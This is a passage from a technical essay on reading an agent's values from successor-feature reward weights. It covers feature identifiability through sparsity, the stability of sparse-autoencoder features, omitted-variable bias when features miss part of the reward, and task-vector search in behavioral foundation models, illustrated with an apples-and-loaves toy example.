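Lachapelle, Deleu and colleagues (2022), in *Synergies between Disentanglement and Sparsity*, prove a result of this kind for features that a network learns from many tasks. Given infinitely many tasks, suppose that the learned features fit every task perfectly with no more non-zero weights than the true features need. Then they must be the true features, reordered and rescaled. Besides enough variety in the features and the tasks, the proof makes two assumptions about the true weights:

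- Among tasks that use the same features, the weights vary freely and don't settle on a few fixed combinations.
- For each feature, the tasks that ignore it between them use all the others.

In the apples and loaves example, the second assumption requires some agents that want only apples and some that want only loaves. Their weights are (1, 0) and (0, 1) on the features (apples, loaves), and (−1, 1) and (1, 0) on (loaves, items). The first pair has two non-zero entries and the second has three, so preferring sparse weights favours the right description.

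Suppose that the only agents available have weights (2, 1) and (1, 2). If we use each agent's reward as a feature, the weights become (1, 0) and (0, 1), which are sparser than the true weights. Preferring sparse weights would then select the wrong features. So this preference helps only if agents have few, separate concerns, which is an assumption about their values.

Lachapelle and colleagues tested the idea by predicting labels from images of simple shapes, where each label was a sparse weighted sum of the true factors plus noise. With a suitable penalty, their method recovered the factors well even when these were strongly correlated, whereas ICA deteriorated. However, the right penalty can't be identified from accuracy on held-out examples, because features that differ only by a linear map fit new data equally well. The same would hold for features used to predict an agent's rewards.

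*Leveraging Task Structures for Improved Identifiability in Neural Network Representations* (2023) identifies the features to the same degree in two stages. Training on many tasks first identifies them up to a linear map. A model of how the tasks are related then leaves only their order and scale undetermined.

Once only the order and scale of the features are undetermined, we can compare two agents on a single feature. If one agent puts twice as much weight on apples as the other, that is true in any units. But we still can't compare one agent's weight on apples with its weight on loaves unless we know the units of both.

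### Sparse features across training runs

If sparsity identifies the true features, separate training runs should find the same ones. The best evidence on this comes from sparse autoencoders, networks that express a language model's internal activations as sums of a few features from a large learned dictionary. This evidence is only indirect for successor features, because sparse autoencoders limit how many features are active at once, not how many have nonzero weights in a task.

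In theory, uniqueness is possible. *Enforcing Orderedness to Improve Feature Consistency* (2025) gives the classical result that there is only one way to write a vector as a sum of at most m dictionary features if any 2m of the features are linearly independent. *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) proves that two trained dictionaries nearly agree, up to order and sign, if both reconstruct the data closely and meet several other conditions.

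In practice, the runs agree only partly. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) compared runs that differed only in their random seed. With a dictionary of 131,000 features for the language model Llama 3 8B, the runs shared only 30% of the features.

Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, trained 96 autoencoders on one layer of GPT-2, a smaller language model. They counted a feature as reappearing if another run had one with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7. The type of sparsity made a big difference:

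| Type of sparsity | Features in at least 95% of other runs | Features in at most 5% | Variance explained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed number of active features (64) | 52% | 10% | 0.89 |
| L1 penalty (about 62 active) | 81% | 0.3% | 0.83 |

More training didn't solve the problem. With a fixed number of active features, about 8% were still unstable after 10 billion tokens of text.

The unstable features in different runs spanned almost the same subspace, which suggests that the runs often learned different bases for the same span. Successor features have the same ambiguity. Gerasimov and colleagues reproduced the effect with artificial data that had 80 features in general directions and 20 in a single plane. Separate runs found the 80 almost every time, but each feature learned for the plane reappeared in only about a quarter of the other runs.

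They also trained autoencoders on a GPT-2 with random weights. Few features were stable, yet automatic methods still produced plausible descriptions of them. Trusting a learned feature just because it is easy to name is therefore risky.

Even "stable" is a loose standard for interpreting weights. *Stable and Steerable Sparse Autoencoders with Weight Regularization* (2026) uses the same similarity cutoff of 0.7, or an angle of about 45°. For vectors with hundreds of entries, a similarity this high is very unlikely to arise by chance, so it is good evidence that two features are related. But the 45° rotation of apples and loaves would also meet the cutoff, with a similarity of 0.707 for each feature, even though it changed the sign of the second weight.

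### Features that the agent can control separately

An older proposal, from Grimm, Higgins and colleagues (2019) in *Disentangled Cumulants Help Successor Representations Transfer to New Tasks*, is to look for features that the agent can control independently. This means that the best policy for setting one feature leaves the expected values of the others unchanged. A cumulant is any signal that the agent sums over time, and here the cumulants are the base features.

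One method divides each of k features into m ranges and learns one policy for reaching each range. It combines the policies with generalized policy improvement, which chooses the action with the highest value under any of the stored policies. The combined policy can provably reach any combination of ranges, and since a task may leave some features unspecified, there are (m + 1)ᵏ possible tasks. Six features with nine ranges each would need 54 policies to cover a million tasks.

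In one experiment, an agent moved around a simple world and dragged two shapes. Features based on the true horizontal and vertical positions transferred much better than rotated versions of them. Agents using the true positions solved most tasks within about 50,000 steps, while a standard agent that learned each task from scratch typically needed more than 400,000.

This is consistent with the rule that a change of basis leaves behaviour unchanged, because Grimm and colleagues divided the features into ranges after rotating them. Ranges of horizontal position are vertical strips, while ranges of a rotated coordinate are slanted strips. Weighted sums of slanted strips can't generally reproduce vertical ones, so the two sets of features have different spans.

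The researchers supplied the features, so the experiment doesn't show that an agent could find such features by itself. The shapes' positions also didn't strictly satisfy the definition. The agent has to stand on a shape to drag it, so moving the shape also moves the agent.

### Features named in advance

If a designer defines the features before anyone fits the weights, the basis can't change. When the first feature is the number of apples, a weight of 2 means a reward of 2 per apple, whatever the random seed. Two laboratories can therefore compare their weights directly, and a change in a weight during training means that the reward has changed. Anyone can check what the feature measures by counting apples. Defining the features in advance also avoids the danger of collapse. *Robust Successor Features* (2026) reports no collapse because its features are given, and it leaves the problem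 of learning them to future work. For claims about values, these advantages probably matter more than the flexibility of learned features.

The designer has to choose the features beforehand. *Behavioral Foundation Models for Quality Diversity* (2026) describes this as the main limitation of successor features, because the agent can then express only rewards within the span of those features.

A designer who names the features also chooses the basis without discovering anything about the agent. A designer who named loaves and total items instead would still get a negative weight on loaves. The names are most informative when there is independent reason to think the agent distinguishes the same things as the designer.

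A compromise is to learn the features, fit the reward, and report the fitted reward for named outcomes instead of the weights. Those rewards are the same in every basis, and an investigator can add new outcomes later. But this works only if the learned features can express the agent's reward.

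## Rewards that the features cannot express

Reporting the fitted reward for each outcome avoids dependence on the choice of basis, but the fitted reward must still lie in the span of the base features, which is the set of all their weighted sums. In an environment with N state-action pairs, a reward function is a list of N numbers, so the space of possible rewards has N dimensions. The span of d independent features has only d dimensions, and changing the basis doesn't enlarge it. If the agent's reward lies outside the span, the agent values something that the features leave out, and the coverage claim is false.

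### Splitting the reward in two

Least squares finds the reward in the span that is closest to the true one. The fitted weights, ŵ = C⁻¹E[rφ], where C is again the average of φφᵀ over the data, divide the reward into two parts:

r = φ·ŵ + e

The first part, φ·ŵ, is the projection of the reward onto the span. The second part, e, is the residual reward. It satisfies E[eφ] = E[rφ] − Cŵ = 0, so it is orthogonal to every feature, and no other weights give a smaller average squared error. The average squared reward therefore equals the sum of the average squares of the two parts, and E[e²]/E[r²] is the share of it that the features cannot express.

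The Q-function splits in the same way. For a fixed policy, Q is a discounted sum of rewards, so adding two reward functions adds their Q-functions. As Sikchi, Tirinzoni and colleagues (2025) show in *Fast Adaptation with Behavioral Foundation Models*,

Q(s, a) = ψ(s, a)·ŵ + Qₑ(s, a)

where Qₑ is the Q-function that the same policy would have if the residual were its only reward. This equation is exact for every policy and every reward. However, least squares makes only the residual reward small, and small residuals can add up over many steps. With γ = 0.99, a residual of 0.1 on every step adds 10 to every Q-value.

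For forward-backward representations, Sikchi and colleagues show that if F is fully trained, the missing term is the error in the predicted visits to each state multiplied by the residual reward. The term is zero if either factor is zero.

They also point out that in the extreme case where the reward is orthogonal to all the features, E[rφ] = 0 and every fitted weight is zero. Suppose an agent wants only music, which plays in a room without food. The counts of apples and loaves are zero in that room, and the reward is zero everywhere else, so rφ is zero on every step. The weights (0, 0) make the agent look indifferent to everything, although it would walk past any amount of food to get to the music.

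Rewards for food can cancel out too. If the data contain apples, loaves and platters equally often, an agent whose reward is 1 for a platter and -0.6 for a single apple or loaf also gets the weights (0, 0).

### Music with the platter

A missing property usually overlaps with the features to some extent, and then part of its value ends up in the weights. Suppose that music plays whenever the agent takes the platter, and that the agent values the music at 1. The apple is still worth 2 and the loaf 1, but the platter is now worth 1.8 + 1 = 2.8. An analyst who counts only apples and loaves fits two weights to these three rewards. (The walking steps have no food and no reward, so they don't affect the fit.)

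If the three outcomes are equally frequent, the fitted weights are about (2.35, 1.35). If the platter is eight times as frequent as each of the others, they are about (2.71, 1.71):

| Outcome | True reward | Fitted reward, equal frequencies | Fitted reward, platter eight times as frequent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apple | 2 | 2.35 | 2.71 |
| Loaf | 1 | 1.35 | 1.71 |
| Platter with music | 2.8 | 2.22 | 2.65 |

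Both fits predict that the agent will choose the apple, while the agent actually prefers the platter. With equal frequencies, the Q-values at the start state split like this:

| Action | ψ·ŵ | Qₑ | True Q |
|---|---|---|---|
| Go left | 2.11 | −0.31 | 1.8 |
| Go right | 2.00 | 0.52 | 2.52 |

The fitted part favours going left by 0.12, but the true Q-function favours going right by 0.72.

We can calculate how much of the music leaks into the weights. If m is the missing property, β is its worth to the agent and w contains the true weights on the visible features, then

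ŵ = w + βC⁻¹E[mφ]

C⁻¹E[mφ] contains the weights for predicting the music from the food. With equal frequencies, it is (0.35, 0.35). Because music comes only with food, the fitted reward weights for apples and loaves include reward that comes from music. If the agent disliked music as much as it now likes it, the fitted reward weights would be (1.65, 0.65). Statisticians call this error in the weights omitted-variable bias.

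The leak depends on the mix of outcomes in the data, which is all that differs between the two fits of the same agent. The mix wouldn't matter if the reward were inside the span, as Ollivier's result on least squares guarantees. When the reward is outside the span, two analysts who study the same agent with different data can report different weights in good faith. Data from the agent's own experience would be especially lopsided, because an agent that likes music takes the platter whenever it can.

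Tu, Chiang and colleagues (2026), in *Task Inference Beyond Least Squares in Behavioral Foundation Models*, describe the same problem in agents that must infer a task from its rewards. Least squares gives more weight to the states that are most common in the data, so it can assign high rewards to low-reward states and vice versa. In the example, the fit with many platters is nearly right for the platter but overestimates the apple and the loaf by 0.71 each.

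The projection can fit the rewards closely and still have the wrong weights. With equal frequencies, it accounts for 95% of the average squared reward. With many platters, it accounts for 98%, but the weights are further from (2, 1) and the predicted choice is still wrong.

If the data contain apples and platters but no loaves, the weights (2, 2.67) reproduce every reward exactly. But the weight on loaves includes the reward from the music, so the weights wrongly predict that the agent prefers a loaf to an apple. Only an observation of a loaf would reveal the mistake.

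### How much a fixed number of features misses

It would be convenient to have features that keep the residual small whatever the agent's reward turns out to be. Ollivier proves that, for two kinds of random reward, all sets of d independent features do equally well on average. The first kind is dense: every state-action pair gets its own independent Gaussian reward, with more variance where the data are sparse. The second kind is a random goal: one pair, drawn from the data, has a reward and all the others have none. In both cases, the average squared error is

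N − d

where N is again the number of state-action pairs. The argument goes as follows:

1. The estimated Q-function, ψ·ŵ, satisfies the Bellman equation exactly for the fitted reward. If we put the true reward into that equation instead, the two sides differ only by the residual reward, so the squared error is the average of e².
2. Take N orthonormal reward functions, chosen so that the first d of them span the features. The random rewards are scaled so that their component along each of these functions has an average square of 1.
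3. The projection keeps the first d components and loses the other N − d.

With 100 pairs and 10 features, the expected loss is 90 percent, whichever ten features we choose. Ollivier concludes that the size of this loss is useless for selecting features, even for someone who can see the rewards.

Hardly anyone's values are independent from one situation to the next, so this figure isn't an estimate for real agents. If an agent cares mostly about food, a few features that count food may miss very little. But that success would come from knowing something about the agent's values in advance. Without that knowledge, adding features reduces the expected loss only one dimension at a time.

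Since the weights contain fewer numbers than the reward, many rewards must share the same weights. In the companion paper, Ollivier proves that, for dense random rewards, the projection φ·ŵ is the average of all the rewards that share the weights ŵ. With equal frequencies, for example, (2.35, 1.35) fits three quite different agents:

| Agent | Apple | Loaf | Platter with music |
|---|---|---|---|
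| Likes music | 2 | 1 | 2.8 |
| Indifferent to music | 2.35 | 1.35 | 2.22 |
| Dislikes music | 2.65 | 1.65 | 1.72 |

The projection is a sensible guess if what agents want outside the span is unrelated to what they want inside it, but it can be a poor one if the two are related, for example if agents that like apples also tend to like music.

The fitted weights can sometimes identify an agent's goal even when the features cannot express its reward. Ollivier notes that they identify it exactly if the agent has a single goal state and no two states have the same features. The projected reward may look nothing like a reward for one state, but an analyst who knows that the agent has only one goal can still work out which state it is.

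### Why some features still lead to better behaviour

Features that miss the same amount of reward can produce very different behaviour. Touati and colleagues describe a ring of n states on which the agent can step left or right. Two features of state s, cos(2πs/n) and sin(2πs/n), are enough to give optimal policies for reaching any state. With 100 states, they capture only 2 percent of the average squared reward for a goal, but the fitted reward peaks at the goal and falls off evenly on both sides, so the agent always takes the shorter way round. In the music example, by contrast, the features captured 95 percent, but the predicted choice was wrong.

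By contrast, the coordinates (x, y) of a position are poor features for reaching goals in a maze. Any weighted sum of them keeps increasing past the goal towards an edge. If the coordinates are measured from the centre, a goal at the centre gets zero weights. Touati and colleagues think several methods for learning features failed in their maze because they are designed to encode the state, which (x, y) already does well.

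What matters for choices is the advantage of each action: its Q-value minus the average Q-value of the actions that the policy takes in that state. Ollivier makes this precise for agents that must stay close to a reference policy π₀, such as the policy that collected the data. Deviating from π₀ incurs a penalty of strength T. If A is the true advantage under π₀ and Â is the advantage calculated from the estimated Q-function, then for large T the agent's gain over π₀, after the penalty, is approximately

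(‖A‖² − ‖Â − A‖²) / (2T(1 − γ))

where ‖·‖² is the average square over the data. The residual reward therefore does harm only if it changes how actions in the same state compare. A residual that is the same on every step raises all Q-values equally and does no harm. In the music example with equal frequencies, the residual is −0.35 for both the apple and the loaf, so it doesn't affect the choice between them in the left room. It matters only at the start, where the agent chooses between the rooms.

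From this formula, Ollivier derives the best d features, which are the mutually orthogonal reward functions with the largest advantages relative to their own size. The answer is the same for dense random rewards, random goals, and sparse rewards scattered over several states. In a deterministic environment, it depends on the discount factor:

- **γ close to 1.** The best features vary slowly across the environment, because an action matters mainly for where it eventually leads. Mathematically, they are the eigenfunctions of Δ⁻¹ + (Δ⁻¹)* with the largest eigenvalues, where Δ = I − P, P contains the transition probabilities under π₀, and the star denotes the adjoint with respect to the data.
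- **γ close to 0.** Only the immediate reward counts, so the best features pick up differences between actions in the same state.

The slowly varying features resemble the Laplacian representation but generally differ from it, for example whenever speed is part of the state. Ollivier gives no algorithm for learning the optimal features and says it is unclear how far the approximation for large T extends in practice.

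Tang, Miao and colleagues (2026), in *SUAF*, separate an action's immediate reward from its later consequences. They show that, for a fixed policy, the number of independent reward directions that affect the delayed part of the advantage is smaller than the number of states. With 20 states and 5 actions, there are 100 state-action pairs but at most 19 such directions. The rest of the reward has no effect on the delayed part of the advantage.

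The immediate part is much harder to compress. In this example, any set of fewer than 80 features leaves the error in the full advantage above a fixed minimum for some reward. Tang and colleagues avoid this minimum by calculating the immediate part exactly and compressing only the delayed part.

Features chosen to produce good behaviour may not describe an agent's values well, because they leave out anything that doesn't affect the choice between actions. For example, an agent might care a great deal about music that plays in every room regardless of its actions. The optimal features would omit the music, and the agent would act just as well without a feature for it.

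### Agents trained on the projected reward

The interpretation of the fitted weights also depends on how the agent got its critic, the component that estimates Q. Some behavioral foundation models, which are agents trained without rewards to handle tasks supplied later, use universal successor features. These cover a family of policies, one for each task vector z. *Improving Zero-Shot Offline RL via Behavioral Task Sampling* (2026) explains that training makes ψ·z the Q-function of the reward φ·z, and that the resulting policies are guaranteed to be optimal only for rewards in the span of the features.

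Suppose a user gives such an agent the reward that includes music. The agent fits the weights, sets z = (2.35, 1.35), and follows the policy it learned for that vector, so it goes left and takes the apple. The fit drops the user's wish for music, but the weights correctly describe the reward the agent is pursuing. Its designers built its critic to be in the span. In practice training is imperfect, and Sikchi and colleagues found that further training on the fitted reward could improve some policies.

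An ordinary agent that learned its critic from the real rewards, including the music, goes right and takes the platter. A researcher who later fits weights to its rewards also gets (2.35, 1.35), but these weights mispredict its choice. They are accurate for the first agent only because its critic was trained differently.

For the ordinary agent, the researcher therefore has to measure the residual left after fitting the reward with the features. If only the critic is available, the researcher can first recover the reward it implies from the Bellman equation, as before. Fitting the Q-values directly with ψ generally gives different weights. In the music example, a least-squares fit to the five Q-values, weighted equally, gives about (2.30, 1.54) instead of (2.35, 1.35). Without the music, both procedures would give (2, 1). A disagreement between them can reveal that the features miss part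 of the reward, if the successor features and the critic are accurate.

If the researcher has noisy reward labels instead, part of the error comes from the noise. *Sparse-TD-JEPA* (2026) splits the expected squared error of the fitted reward, compared with the true reward on the labelled states, into two terms:

(average squared residual) + σ²m/L

σ² is the variance of the noise, m is the number of independent feature directions, and L is the number of labelled states. With σ² = 1 and m = 50, the second term is 0.5 for 100 labels and 0.005 for 10,000. More labels of the same kind don't reduce the first term, so an error that levels off well above zero suggests that the features are missing something the agent values.

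## What missing features cost in trained agents

Behavioral foundation models provide good evidence of how much missing features reduce an agent's performance, because training fixes their features before anyone chooses a reward. Researchers can compare the policy a model returns for a new reward with better policies for the same reward, and look for what causes the difference.

### From a new reward to a policy

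The training data are records, without rewards, of an agent moving around its environment. A single policy network takes a state and a task vector z as inputs and learns to act well under the reward φ·z for many values of z, usually random ones.

A user can then supply a reward, and the model finds a policy in three steps:

1. It labels a sample of recorded states with the reward. Tu and colleagues used 10,000 transitions in most of their tests.
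2. It fits reward weights to this sample, usually by least squares, and uses them as the task vector.
3. It feeds this vector to the policy network along with each new state and takes the action that the network returns.

The network doesn't change in any of these steps. It may have millions of parameters, but it receives information about the user's reward only through z, which typically has at most a few hundred numbers.

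### Better policies at other task vectors

Sikchi and colleagues tested whether these models already contain better policies than the ones least squares selects. They froze the policy network and searched only over z, using rewards from new episodes. They ran the search on four models and 64 tasks, 45 with a simulated humanoid and the rest with simpler bodies. Within a few tens of episodes, the search improved on the least-squares z by 10 to 40%.

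Two methods were used to search for a better z. ReLA trains a small network to estimate the part of the Q-function that the features miss, and moves z in the direction that raises the corrected Q-values. LoLA tries several variations of z from the same starting state and moves towards those that get more reward. After 20 episodes, LoLA had improved performance by about 10% on the simpler bodies and 40% on the humanoid. But it requires resetting the environment to earlier states, which is easy in a simulator and usually impossible for a real robot. ReLA needs no resets, but its performance often fell before it improved.

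Missing features explain only part of these gains. In a separate experiment, Sikchi and colleagues searched for task vectors using either the true reward or the fitted reward φ·z. Searching on recorded data with the fitted reward improved two of the models by about 10 to 15%, so their original training hadn't found the best policies even for rewards inside the span. Searching with the true reward consistently worked better.

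*Improving Zero-Shot Offline RL via Behavioral Task Sampling* gives one reason why the original training falls short. When there are many features, a random task vector z usually gives nearly the same return to everything the agent can do, so the network learns little from it. The paper proposes adding up the discounted features over a stretch of recorded behaviour and rescaling the sum to length 1, which gives the task vector under which that stretch scores highest. Training on these vectors improved performance by 20% on average, but it can't recover rewards outside the span of the features.

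The gains from searching also depend on the tasks. Tu and colleagues ran both search methods on OGBench, a benchmark of maze and object-handling tasks with sparse rewards. With 20 episodes per task, neither method had a higher average success rate than least squares. Averaged over five sets of features, the rates were 28.7% for least squares, 27.7% for LoLA and 20.8% for ReLA. Episodes that never reach the goal probably provide little information for a search that relies on rewards.

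### Preserving the ranking of rewards

Tu and colleagues derive a limit on how much an agent can lose by following a fitted reward r̂ instead of the true reward r. Let ΔM be the difference in expected discounted visits to each state between the best policy for r̂ and the best policy for r. Let Δr = r̂ − r be the error in the fitted reward. Then

loss ≤ ‖ΔM‖₁ · ‖Δr‖∞

The first factor adds up the absolute differences in visits over all states, taking the worst starting state. The second is the largest reward error at any state. The proof has three steps:

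1. A policy's value is the sum over all states of its discounted visits times the reward. The loss is therefore −ΔM·r, which equals ΔM·Δr − ΔM·r̂.
2. The first policy is the best one for r̂, so ΔM·r̂ can't be negative. Dropping it gives loss ≤ ΔM·Δr.
3. A sum of products is at most the total size of one factor times the largest entry of the other.

In the music example with equal frequencies, an agent following the fitted reward goes left to the apple, although the platter with music is better. The two policies differ by 1 visit to each room and 0.9 discounted visits to each of the apple and the platter, or 3.8 in total. The largest reward error is 0.58, for the platter. Multiplying the two gives an upper limit of about 2.2 on the loss, while the actual loss is 0.72.

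The limit is loose, but it shows that a wrong reward does no harm if it leads to the same visits as the right one. Least squares does not account for visits, and it minimizes the average squared error rather than the largest error.

Nobody knows the best policy's visits in advance, so Tu and colleagues try to preserve the ranking of rewards instead. They put the states with high rewards in a set G and the rest in a set N. For rewards that vary continuously, G contains the top 5%. Starting from the least-squares vector ẑ, they adjust z to reduce

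log Σ_G exp(−φ·z) + log Σ_N exp(φ·z) + λE[(φ·z − φ·ẑ)²]

The first term raises the lowest fitted rewards in G, and the second lowers the highest fitted rewards in N. The third keeps the fitted rewards close to the least-squares fit, and a larger λ keeps them closer. The calculation takes about a second and needs no new episodes. Tu and colleagues acknowledge that the link between similar rankings and similar visits is an empirical pattern, not a guarantee.

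For rewards that vary continuously, the adjustment improved 18 of 20 tasks in the DeepMind Control suite, averaged over four sets of features, and 42 of 45 humanoid tasks. The mean return in the Control suite rose from 563 to 619, and the two tasks that got worse lost 1% or less. On OGBench, the average success rate rose for all five sets of features, but individual results varied widely:

| Task | Features | Least squares | Adjusted vector |
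|---|---|---|---|
| Move one cube | TD-JEPA | 20.3% | 55.9% |
| Move two cubes | HILP | 2.8% | 25.6% |
| Medium maze, navigation data | HILP | 74.3% | 87.7% |
| Large maze, stitching data | Forward-backward | 51.5% | 45.7% |
| Move one cube | ICVF | 19.5% | 13.3% |

TD-JEPA, HILP and ICVF are methods for learning features without rewards. "Stitching" data contain only separate pieces of the routes that the agent needs. These results come from three random seeds, and λ differed between sets of features, so small differences in the results mean little.

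Adding features didn't make least squares reliable. In the medium maze, Tu and colleagues trained HILP with different numbers of features and a fixed number of reward labels. Least squares succeeded 74.3% of the time with 50 features but only 9.2% with 500, while the adjusted vector succeeded 79.6% of the time with 500. Bad behaviour is therefore not enough to show that the features lack something the user wants, because the policy network may contain a good policy that the regression fails to select.

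In *Zero-Shot Off-Policy Learning*, Asadulaev, Bobrin and colleagues (2026) attribute this kind of failure to uneven data. They trained a forward-backward model on a ring-shaped area where most of the data lay near the inner edge. For rewards shaped like a square, two circles and a cross, the standard task vector gave blurred reconstructions, whereas their search recovered the shapes well. Their method estimates how often a candidate policy would visit each recorded state, relative to how often that state appears in the data, and weights the recorded rewards accordingly.

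They conclude that the features were expressive enough and the problem was the choice of vector. That is probably only part of the explanation, since exact least squares recovers any reward inside the span, however unevenly the data cover the states. Either the features missed part of these shapes, or the standard formula, which assumes orthonormal features, was inaccurate. The practical gains were modest. Asadulaev and colleagues report that the method raised the average return from 593 to 627 on 16 control tasks, but Tu and colleagues found no average gain from it on OGBench.

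### When the best task vector misstates the reward

The music example shows why good behaviour can require a misleading task vector. The true rewards for the apple, the loaf and the platter with music are 2, 1 and 2.8. Suppose that a perfectly trained model receives one of these vectors:

| Task vector | Fitted reward for apple, loaf, platter | Average squared error | What the agent does |
|---|---|---|---|
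| True food weights, (2, 1) | 2, 1, 1.8 | 0.33 | goes left, takes the apple |
| Least squares, (2.35, 1.35) | 2.35, 1.35, 2.22 | 0.19 | goes left, takes the apple |
| Found by search, (2, 1.6) | 2, 1.6, 2.16 | 0.26 | goes right, takes the platter |

The vector (2, 1.6) reproduces the rewards less accurately than the least-squares vector does, yet it produces the best behaviour. It overvalues loaves, which makes the agent prefer the platter to the apple. The agent has this preference only if its weight on apples is less than 1.5 times its weight on loaves. Since the user values an apple at two loaves, every vector that leads to the platter misrepresents how the user compares the two foods.

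A search based only on returns from the start state could equally well select (1.6, 2), which reverses the preference between apples and loaves. It would miss the mistake because the agent never enters the left room, where it would have to choose between the two foods. Sikchi and colleagues found a similar ambiguity in practice. On the simpler bodies, ReLA and LoLA arrived at different task vectors but performed about equally well after 300 episodes.

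An experiment with 50 target poses for the humanoid gives more direct evidence that a task vector that works well for one reward can encode a different one. Tu and colleagues first fitted a vector to a reward for being close to the target pose, and the humanoid reached the pose in 14% of attempts. They then used the forward-backward model's own vector for the pose, which corresponds to a reward at that pose and nowhere else. The success rate rose to 50%, and average closeness to the pose rose from 0.46 to 0.68, even though the first vector was meant to reward closeness.

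One might hope to read two rewards from z. The first is φ·z, which the policy pursues if training succeeded, and the second is the reward for which someone selected z. Least squares makes the two as close on average as the features allow, but a search for good behaviour may move them further apart. If an investigator finds (2, 1.6) in a deployed agent, it would be a mistake to infer that the user values a loaf at 0.8 apples.

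Whether (2, 1.6) describes the agent's own values depends on what we count as the agent. The policy network alone acts as if it wanted only food. The network and the search together form a larger system that reliably gets music and would choose a different z if the music moved to the left room, so for that system the task vector is more like a plan than a list of values.

### Keeping learned features distinct

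During training, features can also lose the ability to express rewards. *Regularized Latent Dynamics Prediction Is a Strong Baseline for Behavioral Foundation Models* (Jajoo, Sikchi and colleagues, 2026) studies features that a network learns by predicting the next state's features from the current features and the action. This objective also allows the collapse to constant features described earlier. A common safeguard is to predict the output of an older, slowly changing copy of the network. This prevented complete collapse, but the average cosine similarity between different states' features still rose during training.

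Jajoo and colleagues counter this with an orthonormality penalty. Even a penalty coefficient of 0.01 stopped the rise in similarity. They compared the resulting agents on three datasets that mix expert and mediocre behaviour, where a score of 100 roughly matches an expert:

| Simulated robot | Prediction only | Penalty only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah | 49.0 | 51.4 | 88.6 |
| Hopper | 54.6 | 56.1 | 75.5 |
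| Walker2d | 97.5 | 95.1 | 101.3 |

With four seeds per result, the gain on Walker2d is well within the noise. The other two gains are large, and neither prediction nor the penalty alone is enough to produce them.

The span shrinks only when one feature becomes a weighted sum of the others, so Jajoo and colleagues are not strictly right to infer that greater similarity between states reduces it. But similar features do make some rewards very hard to express. Suppose the features are (1, 0.99) for an apple and (0.99, 1) for a loaf. To give the apple a reward of 2 and the loaf a reward of 1, the weights must be about (50.8, −49.2), and an error of 0.01 in the first feature changes the fitted reward by half a unit. In practice, a trained network would therefore fail to represent such rewards accurately well before the span shrinks. These large weights of opposite sign would also be useless as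 a description of what the agent likes.

### Relaxing the linear form

Several methods are designed to avoid the limits of a fixed weighted sum. They generally make the agent's reward harder to interpret, though in different ways.

**Residual critics** keep the weighted sum and add a correction. In ReLA, the correction comes from a network with two hidden layers of 64 units. We can still read the weights, and the size of the correction shows how much they leave out, but we can't tell from it what is missing. In the music example, the correction would lower the value of going left and raise the value of going right, but music, a nicer view or a warmer room could all produce that change. The correction also applies to only one reward and one policy, so we have to retrain the network when either changes.

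**Proto successor measures**, one of the four models that Sikchi and colleagues tested, keep the reward linear but learn features from a large collection of arbitrary policies, so the features don't depend on a prior choice of reward functions. Each policy picks its actions according to a fixed random seed, and the method approximates the policy's future visits by a weighted combination of shared components plus an offset. Reading the task vector is no harder than before, but the model now has a second set of coefficients, which identify policies. Those coefficients describe where a policy goes, so interpreting them as preferences would be a mistake.

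**Auto-regressive features**, which Cetin, Touati and Ollivier proposed in 2024, make the task vector a nonlinear function of the reward. The model first computes a coarse part of the task vector, which determines the features used for the finer parts. For example, the first part might indicate that a task is about food, and the next feature could then distinguish apples from loaves. For a task about shelter, the same position in the vector could distinguish warm rooms from cold ones. This lets a short vector describe many more tasks, but two agents' weights in that position can be compared only if the earlier parts of their vectors agree.

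**Successor feature representations** allow the reward to be any function R of the features. Reinke and Alameda-Pineda (2021), in *Successor Feature Representations*, replace the expected sum of future features with a forecast of how often each combination of features will occur:

ξ(s, a, φ) = Σₖ γᵏ p(φₜ₊ₖ = φ | s, a, π)

The Q-function is then the sum or integral of R(φ)ξ(s, a, φ) over all feature combinations. Ordinary successor features are the special case where R is linear. A nonlinear R can express a preference for a particular amount of something, such as one loaf rather than five.

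In the music example, this method gives the right Q-values even though music is not one of the features. The platter is the only outcome with the features (0.6, 0.6), so R can assign it a reward of 2.8. However, an analyst seeing this reward function would probably conclude that the agent likes variety in its food. The method would fail if some platters came without music, because R must assign the same reward to outcomes with the same features.

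This flexibility requires replacing the d weights with a whole function, R. With ten features that each take five values, R can have nearly 10 million separate entries. The forecast can also be wrong. Reinke and Alameda-Pineda prove that their algorithm finds the correct ξ only up to an added function that contributes nothing to the value under the current reward. They call such additions "meaningless for reinforcement learning", which is true as long as the reward stays the same. But if an apple is worth 2 and a loaf 1, a forecast with one extra loaf and half an apple too few gives the correct Q-value but is wrong about what the agent will eat.

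## How the agent's policy enters its successor features

In Q = ψ·w, ψ depends on w even if a designer has named a complete set of features in advance. This is because ψ predicts the features the agent will encounter under its policy, and that policy depends partly on w. In the apples-and-loaves example, ψ for going left is (0.9, 0) only if the agent will then take the apple.

*Constructing an Optimal Behavior Basis for the Option Keyboard* (2025) explains that ψ still gives a fixed policy's value under any reward in the features' span. But when new weights make a different policy optimal, the old policy's ψ doesn't give the new policy's value.

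### New weights with old forecasts

Suppose the agent's tastes reverse, so that its weights become (1, 2), and it multiplies them by its old successor features:

| Action at the start | Old ψ | Old ψ·(1, 2) | ψ of the new best policy | Its value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Go left | (0.9, 0) | 0.9 | (0, 0.9) | 1.8 |
| Go right | (0.54, 0.54) | 1.62 | (0.54, 0.54) | 1.62 |

The agent goes right and gets 1.62, although going left and taking the loaf is worth 1.8. The weights are correct, and the old ψ is still a correct forecast for an agent that takes the apple. But in the left room, this agent would now take the loaf, because the loaf is worth 2 and the apple is worth 1. A researcher who edits an agent's weights to see how it would act with different values can make the same mistake by keeping the old ψ.

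The policy can get into the weights as well. *Predictive representations can link model-based reinforcement learning to model-free mechanisms* writes the value of a state as

V(s) = Σ M(s, s′) Σ π(a|s′)R(s′, a)

where the sums run over the states s′ and the actions a. M is the successor representation under π, and the inner sum is the average reward in state s′ under the same policy. With one feature per state, this average is the weight. In the example, the left room then has a weight of 2 and the right room 1.8. An agent that prefers loaves, with an apple worth 1 and a loaf worth 2, gets exactly the same weights, because it takes the loaf in the left room. The two agents have opposite tastes, and only their policies show it. Weights on states can therefore describe tastes only if the features also distinguish what the agent does there.

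### The best value as a function of the weights

To find the best Q-value for given weights, we have to compare policies:

Q*(s, a; w) = max ψ^π(s, a)·w, where the maximum is over all policies π

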